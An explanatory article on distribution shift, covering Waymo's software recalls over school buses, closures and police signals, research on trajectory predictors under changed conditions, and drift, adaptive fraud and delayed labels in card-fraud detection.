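The 13 incidents from April and May that the recall report describes fell on only three days. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a layout that one car misreads is likely to cause the same mistake in the next car, whereas when one human driver misses a closure sign, the next usually notices it. To the operator, the failure is sudden even if the fleet handles most closures well.

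### Several reasons for passing a school bus

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed such buses in Atlanta and in Austin, Texas, apparently for at least three different reasons.

In the Atlanta incident that led NHTSA to open its first investigation, the car stopped beside the bus and then drove around the front of it while students were getting off. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*. If so, the sensors could not have detected the signal to stop for the planner to use, although a stopped school bus with children around it is a strong hint that cars should stop.

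The recall report describes a second mechanism. Waymo's software had long included a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. The rule had caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

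The rule was receiving different predictions as input, although the buses and the rule itself had not changed. An upgrade to one part of a system can thus cause a distribution shift for another part, even when nothing on the road is unfamiliar. Testing the new predictor on its own might not reveal this, since its predictions could be more accurate on average and still trigger the rule at the wrong moment.

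Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November 2025. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a third kind of failure, which occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had been right to stop, and its request for help was a reasonable response to uncertainty. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

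By late January, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, some of them after the recall, according to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the correction worked, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which cites the agency's filing. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA as saying it opened the query because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had further improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

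The cars kept passing buses, and most of the incidents came after the correction, but the correction may still have had some effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and about 15 weeks passed between then and the start of March. Even if the weekly number of incidents had fallen by a quarter, most would still have come after the correction. Some of the later incidents may also have had a different cause, as the January incident in Austin did.

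### Signals that disappear

Waymo's other recall of 19 November 2026 concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view, The Straits Times reports. According to the filing, as described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signalled to it on 8 May 2026, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

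Here the system lacked information from earlier in the scene, as it did in Tempe when the software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history. The system also needs a different kind of memory for an officer's signal than for a moving car's position. The car's last known position is useless after a few seconds, but an order to stop remains in force until the officer gives another one. If the system keeps the order too long, the car will still be waiting after the officer has left. Waymo finished installing an update for this problem on 6 November.

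Waymo's cars shut down during the December 2025 power outage in San Francisco, an incident CBS News lists among the company's software problems. A power outage leaves all drivers facing completely dark traffic lights, a rare state for a familiar object. California drivers must treat a dark light as a stop sign, which means taking turns with other drivers who may be unsure of the rule.

Stopping is a cautious response to an unclear signal for a single car, but if hundreds of cars stop in the same part of a city, they can block the streets. Remote workers can also be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. If 500 cars each need one 30-second answer every ten minutes, 25 workers have to answer without a break. A staff large enough for ordinary days, when only a few cars need help at a time, would quickly fall behind.

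### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo says its cars have far fewer crashes than human drivers do. In December 2025, the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with human drivers in the cities where it operates. By November 2026, according to Potter, it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury, on trips without a specialist behind the wheel.

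These are Waymo's own calculations, but NPR notes that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled the year before as the company put more cars on the road. The decline is relative to Waymo's own earlier crash rate, not to the rate for human drivers.

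Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers is fairer when both drive in similar conditions. If people also drive through storms and on freeways while Waymo's cars avoid them, comparing the two within the same city is not enough. Each time Waymo restricts where its cars go, the human figures need to be adjusted to match.

Waymo makes a similar comparison for a single crash. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said, in a statement Blad quotes, that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

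The speed before braking matters here as much as the reaction. Braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a roughly fixed amount, in this case about 17² − 6² = 253. Since 15² is 225, a car going 15 mph would have stopped before reaching the same point. This rough calculation ignores reaction time, which would also favour the slower car. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools, including their speed.

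It is too early for a fair comparison with Tesla, because measuring a rate of serious crashes takes many millions of miles. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driverless Cybercab one day after the service launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Even if Waymo's figures are exactly right, its cars could still be dangerous in rare scenes. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 9, a reduction of 91%. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 involves an unusual condition in which Waymo's cars crash 100 times as often as humans. Over the same distance, humans would have 0.01 crashes in that condition and Waymo's cars would have 1. Waymo's total would rise from 9 to 10, which is still a 90% reduction.

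Most of the incidents in the recall reports involved no collision, so they do not affect the crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November. But the chance of a collision in each could have been as high as 24%, because even at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of no collisions in 11 independent incidents. These incidents were not fully independent, since three happened on the same day in the same closure, so they provide even less evidence about how dangerous it is to drive into a construction zone.

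## Predicting other road users under changed conditions

Waymo's school-bus recall followed a change in how its software predicted other road users. Researchers can use recorded traffic to test prediction separately from the rest of a self-driving system, and can choose how the test scenes differ from the training scenes.

A trajectory predictor takes the recent positions, speeds and headings of nearby road users, usually along with a map of the lanes. In the main public datasets, this history covers one to five seconds. The predictor outputs several possible paths for the next few seconds and gives each a probability, because the same history can lead to different futures.

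### Scoring a set of futures

Suppose a car slows down before a junction and then turns right. A predictor had proposed six futures for it:

| Predicted future | Probability | Distance from the car's true final position |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on at a steady speed | 50% | 18 m |
| Straight on, slowing | 20% | 11 m |
| Left turn | 12% | 25 m |
| Stop at the line | 8% | 9 m |
| Fast right turn | 6% | 4 m |
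| Slow right turn | 4% | 1.5 m |

The minimum final displacement error over six futures is the smallest distance in the last column, 1.5 m. The minimum average displacement error is the smallest distance when each future's distance is averaged over the whole path, not just measured at the end. The miss rate is the share of scenes in which none of the futures comes within a set distance of the truth. With a limit of 2 m, this scene is a hit. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a predicted path comes very close to another road user's actual path.

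The displacement scores do not depend on the probabilities. A planner that relied on the most probable future here would be wrong by 18 m, but the predictor still scores 1.5 m.

### Holding out the unusual scenes

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) builds three tests from about 45,000 scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each test holds out the 15% of scenes that are most unusual in some respect, whereas researchers usually pick test scenes at random.

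- **Irrelevant road users.** Human labellers had marked which road users influenced the car's driving. The researchers held out the scenes with the most irrelevant road users and deleted these from the scenes, which should leave a good prediction unchanged. (An appendix describes the test scenes as crowded, which fits them only before the deletion.)
- **Risky scenes.** The researchers scored how much each scene demanded of the car for safety, for example because other vehicles' paths crossed its own, and held out the highest scores.
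- **Road layouts.** They grouped the maps by structure and held out the most distinctive groups. These were mainly long, straight roads with few crossings, and so simpler than the training roads.

They trained four predictors (AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and a reduced version of MTR) and, for comparison, a small "naive" network that received only the car's own past motion, without the map or other road users. The table gives the minimum final displacement error on the held-out scenes, with the change from familiar scenes in brackets.

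| Model | Random split | Irrelevant road users | Risky scenes | Road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.3 m (+1%) | 2.9 m (+21%) | 2.4 m (+11%) | 2.9 m (+8%) |
| AutoBot | 2.5 m (−1%) | 3.3 m (+27%) | 3.3 m (+21%) | 3.5 m (+37%) |
| MTR | 3.3 m (0%) | 3.9 m (+21%) | 3.5 m (+11%) | 3.5 m (+8%) |
| SceneTransformer | 4.3 m (+1%) | 5.5 m (+23%) | 4.1 m (+8%) | 4.6 m (+17%) |
| Naive | 10.7 m (+1%) | 12.8 m (+12%) | 11.3 m (+3%) | 7.7 m (−5%) |
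| Mean change | under 1% | +21% | +11% | +13% |

Navarro and colleagues write that learned predictors "tend to degrade sharply" in scenes that are poorly represented in their training data. The learned models did lose accuracy in such scenes, but all of them remained far more accurate than the naive model. Even in the road-layout test, where the gap was narrowest, the worst learned model had about 60% of the naive model's error. Each test also compares only two groups of scenes, familiar and unusual, so it cannot show whether error rises gradually or abruptly as scenes become less familiar.

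The naive model helps separate distribution shift from difficulty. Deleting other road users cannot affect it, because it never receives them as input. Its error still rose by 12% in that test, so the car's own motion must have been harder to predict in those scenes, or less like the motion in training. The four learned models performed 23% worse on average, probably partly for the same reason.

The road-layout test is better evidence that the shift itself hurt performance. The naive model did slightly better on the simple, straight roads, while all four learned models did worse. They had been trained on complicated junctions, and some of what they learned did not carry over to simpler roads.

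Small differences in the table may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model only once per test. The naive model's error on familiar scenes was 10.6 m with the random split and 8.0 m in the road-layout test, and its error on held-out scenes also fell by about 3 m. Both tests divide the same pool of scenes, so easier scenes cannot explain lower errors on both parts. One training run probably went better than the other.

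Distance errors can also understate safety risks. In the risky scenes, the mean final error rose by only 11%, the smallest increase of the three tests, but the collision rate rose by 26%. Wayformer's collision rate went from 5.2% to 6.6%, and AutoBot's from 2.2% to 3.2%. More traffic in these scenes may explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it, because the naive model's collision rate rose by only 8%. These collisions are overlaps between predicted and recorded paths, and no car acted on the predictions.

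### Why accurate models can look unstable

Navarro and colleagues also give each model two scores that combine several error measures. Quality compares the naive model's errors with the model's own. Stability compares the model's errors under a random split with its errors when the unusual scenes are held out. Higher is better for both, and these are the averages over the three tests:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
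|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The two rankings are nearly reversed, mostly because stability measures relative change. In the test with irrelevant road users, Wayformer's error grew by 0.5 m, or 21%, while the naive model's grew by 1.4 m, or only 12%, because its error was already much larger. The naive model also uses neither a map nor other vehicles' movements, so it cannot lose the benefit of either.

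The naive model's first place in stability depends on its unusually good training run in the road-layout test, where it scored 1.19, compared with 0.95 in the other two tests. Wayformer is still the best of these models for unfamiliar roads because it had the lowest displacement error in all three tests, despite its modest stability.

### Deleting cars that should not matter

The labels of irrelevant road users come from an earlier experiment in *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022). Five people watched each scene and marked every road user that influenced the driving of the car recording it. The researchers treated a road user as relevant if at least one person had marked it, and on average 13% were relevant. They then deleted all the others and compared the predictions for the recording car before and after.

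For MultiPath++, one of the predictors tested, the minimum average displacement error rose only 5%, from 0.376 m to 0.395 m. Errors on individual scenes changed much more, by an average of 0.141 m up or down, or 38% of the original average error. The overall average changed less because increases and decreases cancel out. If one scene's error rises from 0.3 m to 0.5 m and another's falls from 0.5 m to 0.3 m, the average stays the same although both predictions have changed.

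Deleting the irrelevant road users improved the prediction in 43% of scenes. The prediction changed by no more than 0.1 m in most scenes, but by over 1 m in a few, and by as much as 8 m in some. In one scene where the car turned right, the predictor no longer included a right turn among its predicted futures after the deletion.

Across the models, deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by an average of 0.131 m per scene, compared with 0.051 m when the number deleted only matched the number of relevant ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest several causes, including that scenes with few road users were rare in training. Some predictions also broke the rules of the road once the other vehicles were gone. The models may have been using those vehicles as a shortcut for locating the road, since parked cars usually line it, even though they had a map. When the researchers randomly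 dropped stationary road users during training, the per-scene change in error for one version of MultiPath++ fell from 0.226 m to 0.183 m, and its ordinary error also fell.

*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) criticises the test because the labellers judged road users one at a time, while the researchers removed them in groups. Two pedestrians may both block a car's path, for example, so removing only one changes nothing but removing both does. Labellers also did not have to trace indirect influence, so in a queue of five cars they would mark only the one directly ahead. If the other four disappear, it might be sensible to predict that the remaining car will drive on. Some of the measured sensitivity may therefore be reasonable.

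### Bending the road ahead

Other researchers change the map instead of the traffic. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) generated realistic new road shapes for existing scenes. Their method adds turns in front of a vehicle but keeps its past motion and the road behind it unchanged (*Stay on Track*, 2023). A predictor that mostly continues the past motion will predict that the vehicle leaves the new road. Bahari and colleagues could make predictions leave the road in more than 60% of scenes.

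That figure shows how often a damaging change exists, so it is higher than the failure rate on ordinary roads would be. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) instead averages over different types and degrees of bend. On Argoverse 2, another large driving dataset, Wayformer's off-road score rose from 0.68 to 4.16 when the roads were bent, and AutoBot's rose from 0.30 to 1.19, where lower is better. The predicted paths left the road several times as much as they had on the original roads, where they had done so very little.

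Engineers can prevent most of these errors by building the road's boundaries into the predictor. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes the left and right boundaries of the permitted route from the map. At each point along the route, a network outputs two weights that add up to 1, and the path runs through the weighted average of the boundaries. The path therefore stays between the boundaries whatever the weights are. If the boundaries are 7 m apart and the weights are 0.25 for the left and 0.75 for the right, the path is 5.25 m from the left edge. A further step turns the path into a movement that a real vehicle could make.

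Under the damaging road changes, this method had an off-road rate of 1%, compared with 66% for a comparable learned predictor. It did slightly worse on some ordinary scores but had a better final displacement error. But the constraint depends on a correct map and on drivers who follow it. It could make predictions worse if roadworks send traffic across the usual boundary or if a driver pulls onto the verge.

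### Training in one place and testing in another

Moving a predictor to a new city changes the roads and traffic it encounters, and often the sensors too. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of the predictor QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 combinations. The datasets come from countries including the United States, Germany and China, and some contain mainly pedestrians.

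To measure how far apart two datasets are, the researchers trained another network to summarise each scene in a few dozen numbers. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the distribution of training scenes approximates the distribution of test scenes. Error rose with this distance, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. The rank correlation between error and the difference in average speed alone was 0.62. Because rank correlation depends only on order, it can't distinguish a gradual rise in error from a sudden jump at some distance.

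The divergence depends on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. Suppose each scene is described by a single number, which has the same average in two datasets but a standard deviation of 1 in one and 10 in the other. If the training data are the wide set and the test data the narrow one, the divergence is 1.8. If the sets are swapped, it is 47, because many test scenes lie far outside anything common in training. Similarly, the Waymo data approximated nuScenes, a smaller dataset from the United States and Singapore, much better than nuScenes approximated the Waymo data. Measures that ignore direction predicted the transfer results less well, which suggests that how well the training data cover the test scenes matters more than how similar the two datasets are.

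Country only partly predicted how similar two datasets were. Three German highway datasets overlapped, but a Chinese highway dataset clustered with two American ones, perhaps because traffic flowed similarly in all three.

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, compared transfer in both directions between Argoverse 2 and the Waymo data. They expected models trained on the larger Waymo set to transfer better, but these models did much worse on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo scenes. Yao and colleagues' own model, EP-Q, which represents paths as smooth polynomial curves, gave the following average errors for its most probable path:

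| Training data | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 (about 200,000 scenes) | 1.16 m | 1.14 m |
| Waymo (about 472,000 scenes) | 1.46 m | 0.82 m |

Each model predicts less accurately on the other's dataset than the model trained there. The columns show this by comparing the two models on the same scenes. On Argoverse 2, the Waymo-trained model's error is 26% higher than that of the model trained on Argoverse 2. On Waymo, the Argoverse 2-trained model's error is 39% higher than that of the model trained on Waymo. The rows compare each model's error across the two datasets. The Waymo-trained model's error is 78% higher on Argoverse 2 than on Waymo, while the Argoverse 2-trained model does no worse on Waymo than on Argoverse 2, largely because the Argoverse 2 scenes are harder.

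Yao and colleagues suggest two reasons for this difference. First, they gave every model five seconds of history, while the Waymo task normally provides 1.1 seconds, so the difficult manoeuvre in a Waymo scene may have been over before the prediction began. Second, the Waymo recordings contain less noise. They report experiments that support the first explanation, but say that both need further research. Still, training on more than twice as many scenes from elsewhere gave worse results on Argoverse 2 than training on its own data.

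*STEP* (2025) reports that predictors trained only on Argoverse 2, a dataset from the United States, did substantially worse on German roundabouts than predictors trained on those roundabouts. After further training on a small part of the German data, they did as well as the locally trained predictors, and sometimes better. The models FJMP and Wayformer scored about the same on Argoverse 2 but differed greatly on the roundabouts, as one would expect from D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification.

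Additional training can also make a predictor less accurate on the data it was first trained on. When Westny and colleagues retrained predictors on a second dataset, error on the first tended to rise more when the two datasets differed more. The rank correlation was 0.73, but it was calculated from only 20 pairs of datasets and has a 95% confidence interval from 0.40 to 0.91.

Transfer test results can look too favourable if the training and test datasets cover the same places. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the nuScenes and nuPlan datasets both include Boston and Singapore. It therefore uses only nuPlan's Pittsburgh scenes for training.

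### When the error changes the driving decision

In most of these tests, average error rose by between a few per cent and 100 per cent. Whether this affects a car's driving depends on where the error places other road users. If a predictor places a car 40.5 m ahead instead of 40 m, the planner will hardly react. But suppose the next lane is 3.5 m wide, and a car 1.9 m wide is driving in it, 0.4 m off-centre towards the planner's lane. The car's side is then 0.4 m from the line, so a sideways error of 0.5 m is enough to move its predicted position across. With an error of this size, the planner may brake for a car that is staying in its lane, or fail to brake for one that is leaving it.

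Ordinary displacement scores give equal weight to errors of the same size, whether or not they affect the car's own plan. *AdvDO* (2022) uses an alternative by Ivanovic et al. that weights each error by how much a change in the prediction would alter the plan's cost.

The probabilities a system assigns to its predictions can matter more than the distance between the closest prediction and what happens. On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), when another car crept out of a driveway towards the Zoox vehicle's lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered right in anticipation, while the other car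 stayed where it was. The minimum final displacement error would have been close to zero if one of the predicted futures had the car stopping, even with a probability of 2%.

Zoox found through simulation and analysis that the problem would occur only above 40 mph. A faster car has less time to correct its plan, so the same wrong prediction can be harmless up to some speed and cause a crash above it. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 27 m to stop from 40 mph but 10 m from 25 mph. A slower robotaxi could presumably have waited to see that the other car had stopped.

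Vehicles moving in unusual ways can also mislead a predictor until it is too late for the car to avoid them. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's motion and hit it, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Nobody was injured. Tow trucks and pickups are familiar, but this pickup was facing one direction and moving in another, and the second car's software had not learned from the first collision.

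In March 2023, a car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, collided with an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise later recalled the software over its predictions for articulated vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), as quoted by InsideEVs, explains that the rear section of such a bus could block the car's view of the front section. The software could then rely on an outdated assumption that the front was still moving forward and predict that the rear would follow, even while the bus was slowing down and the car's sensors could still detect its rear section.

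## Fraud detection when fraud and spending change

Fraudsters look for payments that a fraud scorer will miss, whereas other drivers rarely try to mislead a trajectory predictor. A fraudster finds out at once whether a payment went through, but the bank may need weeks to learn that it was fraudulent.

### From payment to label

Suppose a card's owner pays £12 for lunch in Leeds, and 40 minutes later someone in Lisbon uses the card number to buy a £400 phone online.

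1. The bank checks that the card is active and has enough credit, and simple hand-written rules refuse obvious frauds.
2. The system updates the card's running features. Spending in the last hour is now £412, and the distance from the last purchase is about 1,800 km.
3. A trained model combines these features with the details of the payment into a score, say 0.91.
4. The system compares the score with its thresholds. It might block payments that score 0.95 or more, refer those between 0.80 and 0.95 to an investigator, and let the rest through.
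5. The bank learns the label, which says whether the payment was fraudulent. An investigator can find out by phoning the owner. If the payment went through unchecked, the owner has to notice it and dispute it, often weeks later. If nobody disputes it, the bank eventually records it as honest.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on their industrial partner's. In that system, only hand-written rules block payments. The trained model scores payments after the bank has authorised them, and investigators use its alerts to stop further fraud on the same card. Investigators usually take between a few minutes and several days to check an alert, according to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022). Other systems reject payments immediately. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*,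 describe one at the payments company Ant International that has 250 milliseconds to make each decision, of which retrieving the payment history takes 50 to 60.

### What a change does to a million payments

Suppose a bank processes a million payments, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Its system has a recall of 80%, meaning it catches 1,600 of the frauds, and it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the legitimate payments, or 998 of them. Precision is the share of alarms that are real frauds, which here is 1,600 out of 2,598, or 62%.

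Then half of the frauds become a new kind that the system catches only 20% of the time, and honest customers start to spend differently, which raises the false-alarm rate to 0.5%. The table shows the effect of each change alone and of both together.

| | Before | New fraud only | More false alarms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 1,600 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 998 | 998 | 4,990 | 4,990 |
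| Recall | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | 62% | 50% | 24% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 99.86% | 99.80% | 99.46% | 99.40% |

The change in honest spending causes most of the drop in precision, because honest payments outnumber frauds by 499 to 1. Accuracy hardly changes in any column.

Investigators would notice the loss of precision within days, since they would be phoning many more honest customers, but the bank would not learn of the loss of recall until cardholders disputed the fraudulent payments the system had missed. The number of alarms would rise from 2,598 to 5,990, so a team just large enough to check the old number would leave more than half unchecked. If the bank capped the number of alarms instead, honest payments with high scores would displace some frauds from the list.

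Banks accept different levels of precision for different decisions, so low precision is not a failure in itself. When people apply to open accounts, banks usually limit false alarms to 5% of honest applicants, according to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022). About 1% of the applications in that study were fraudulent. At that limit, even a system that caught every fraudulent application would have a precision of only 17%.

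### Fraudsters adapt

Han and colleagues looked at what people did after Ant's system rejected a payment. They examined 361 such cases in a cluster of payment histories that mostly showed attempts to evade controls. The next attempt was at the same merchant in 95.6% of them, and the median gap was 4.8 minutes. Outside the cluster and its surroundings, the figures were 70.7% and 22.8 hours.

In one example from the cluster, the fraudster changed the card after a rejection but kept the same device and internet address. After another rejection, the fraudster changed both card and device, and the third attempt succeeded two minutes after the first.

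Changing the card defeats any running feature computed separately for each card, because the new card's history contains none of the rejected attempts. A history for each device would have linked the first two attempts, and a history for each internet address would have linked all three. Ant's model uses separate histories for the user, the card and the device, which makes this evasion harder but evidently not impossible.

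Other fraudsters make an account look ordinary for a while before misusing it, which Han and colleagues call account nurturing. The running state then resembles those the scorer has learned to associate with honest customers. This state is well inside the training range, unlike the states that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu blame for failures on long sequences, so a check for unfamiliar states would not flag it.

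Real data mix fraudsters' adaptation with every other change, so its cost to a bank is hard to measure. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues simulated this adaptation in *Turning the Tables* (2022). Each of their Bank Account Fraud datasets contains a million artificial account applications, generated from eight months of a real bank's records. In one version, they added two columns that helped identify fraud among applicants in one age group for six months and then stopped helping, as if fraudsters had learned to hide those signs.

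The researchers trained 100 versions of LightGBM, a standard boosted-tree model, on the first six months of data and tested them on the last two. The models caught much less fraud than on a version of the data where the columns stayed useful, and the models that did best on the unaltered data did not always do best on this one. The size of the drop depends on how useful the researchers made the columns, so it does not measure how much real fraudsters gain by adapting.

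### Honest customers change their habits

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, studied 21.8 million European card payments from September 2013 to January 2014. Each day, their classifiers picked the 100 payments they rated riskiest. The share of these that were fraudulent fell substantially in December, even though the classifiers were retrained daily. The researchers attribute the fall to changes in spending before Christmas.

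Running features can adjust to new habits even though the model's parameters are fixed. Suppose a scorer compares each purchase with the card's running average, in which the newest purchase has a weight of 0.1. A customer who has always spent £20 per purchase starts spending £60. The first £60 purchase is 3 times the average. By the eleventh, the average has risen to £46, so the purchase is only 1.3 times the average.

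The bank gets a few false alarms at most when one customer changes habits, but a sudden wave of them when millions change in the same week. For this feature, the wave would subside within weeks for cards that people use daily and last for months for cards they use once every two weeks.

The 2020 lockdowns were presumably a change of this kind, as people who had bought in shops began to buy online. But the payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied end in 2015, and there seem to be few published measurements of how fraud models performed in 2020.

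### Labels come late

Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* that frauds tend to be discovered and labelled quickly, while the bank labels most honest payments only after a fixed period. A training set of all the labels from the past week would therefore contain far too high a share of frauds.

When disputes arrive late, the system can miss many frauds of a new kind before it has a chance to learn from them. Suppose disputes take four weeks to reach the bank in the example, and the new kind accounts for 1,000 frauds a week, of which the system misses 800. It will miss 3,200 before the first disputes reach the training data. Until then, the bank can learn only from the 200 it catches each week, which are the ones that look most like the old frauds.

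Investigators give feedback quickly, but only on the few payments the model flags. The 2015 study by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how best to combine this feedback with the late labels. It assumed that investigators checked the 100 riskiest payments each day and that all other labels arrived after seven days. The table gives the average share of those 100 payments that were fraudulent.

| What the classifier learned from | 2013–14 data | 2014 data |
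|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Late labels and feedback in one training set | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Feedback only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| One classifier for each, with their scores averaged | 69.7% | 65.7% |

Combining the feedback and the late labels in one training set hardly helped, because the late labels far outnumbered the feedback. Training two classifiers gave the feedback more influence. The feedback may help because it is recent, because it consists of risky payments like those the classifier has to rank, or both. This comparison does not separate the two effects.

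In a later study, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found better evidence that the delay in getting labels itself does harm. They compared a classifier trained on a complete set of labels from the last seven days, which no bank could have in practice, with one trained on eight days of labels that were a week old. The classifier with fresh labels gave more precise alerts.

Faster updating does not make up for missing labels. On data that included about 6.5 million real bank transfers, Amekoe and colleagues compared models that learn from each label as it arrives with models retrained in batches. The continuously learning models did no better overall. Late labels also disable drift detectors that monitor a model's errors, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) notes.

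### Some labels never come

When the system blocks a payment and nobody investigates, the bank never finds out whether the payment was fraudulent. Jesus and colleagues describe the same problem, called selective labelling, in account applications, where a bank sees what happens to the applicants it accepts but not to those it rejects.

A fraud model can lose its ability to detect a type of fraud if the bank retrains it only on payments it let through. Suppose 1,000 payments share a pattern, and 900 of them are fraudulent. The model blocks 950 and lets through the 50 that look safest, of which 5 are fraudulent. Fraud then makes up 10% of this pattern in the new training data instead of 90%, and the retrained model may stop blocking these payments.

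If the bank recorded every blocked payment as a fraud, the new model would be trained on the old model's mistakes. After the changes in the million-payment example, the training data would contain 4,990 honest payments labeled "fraud" and only 1,000 real frauds that the system had blocked. A model trained on this data would probably keep blocking the honest customers.

Missing labels also distort the bank's view of its model's performance. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), measured performance is merely out of date if the delay and which labels arrive are unrelated to the model's decisions and the true answers, but biased if they depend on either. Waiting longer will not correct this bias.

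One remedy is a random audit, in which the bank lets through, say, 1% of the payments it would otherwise block and waits to see which ones customers dispute. Before the changes in the example, this would release about 26 payments, 16 of them fraudulent. The estimated precision would be 62%, with a 95% margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the audit could detect a fall to 17% but not a fall to 50%.

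Asking investigators to check some less suspicious payments would also produce labels. In their later study, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider this unrealistic because investigators have little time and would ignore such requests. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless presents a card-fraud system with a built-in method for choosing which payments to check.

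Statisticians often correct for selective data by giving more weight to under-represented kinds of example. A payment that investigators had a 50% chance of checking counts twice, and one they had a 1% chance of checking counts 100 times. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied this correction to investigators' feedback, the alerts became less precise. The payments that investigators were most likely to check were also the most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction gave the least weight to the most useful examples. The same correction worked when the researchers drew the training payments at random from those above €500, because that choice did not depend on whether a payment was fraudulent.

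### Tests on later payments

All these problems unfold over time, so a test can reveal them only if it keeps payments in chronological order. Many researchers instead assign payments at random to training and test sets. The model then trains on payments made after those in the test, including later examples of the same fraud.

Suppose thieves use one card for five frauds in a week, and a researcher puts a random 80% of payments into the training set. If one of these frauds lands in the test set, there is a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) that at least one of the other four is in the training set. A model that can recognise the card will catch that fraud easily. In reality, the bank would have blocked the card after detecting the first fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues withheld the card number from their classifiers for this reason.

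*Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) reviewed studies of card fraud and found that most did not split their data by time. Many also prepared the data before splitting it, for example by creating artificial frauds modeled on real ones, which leaked test-set information into training.

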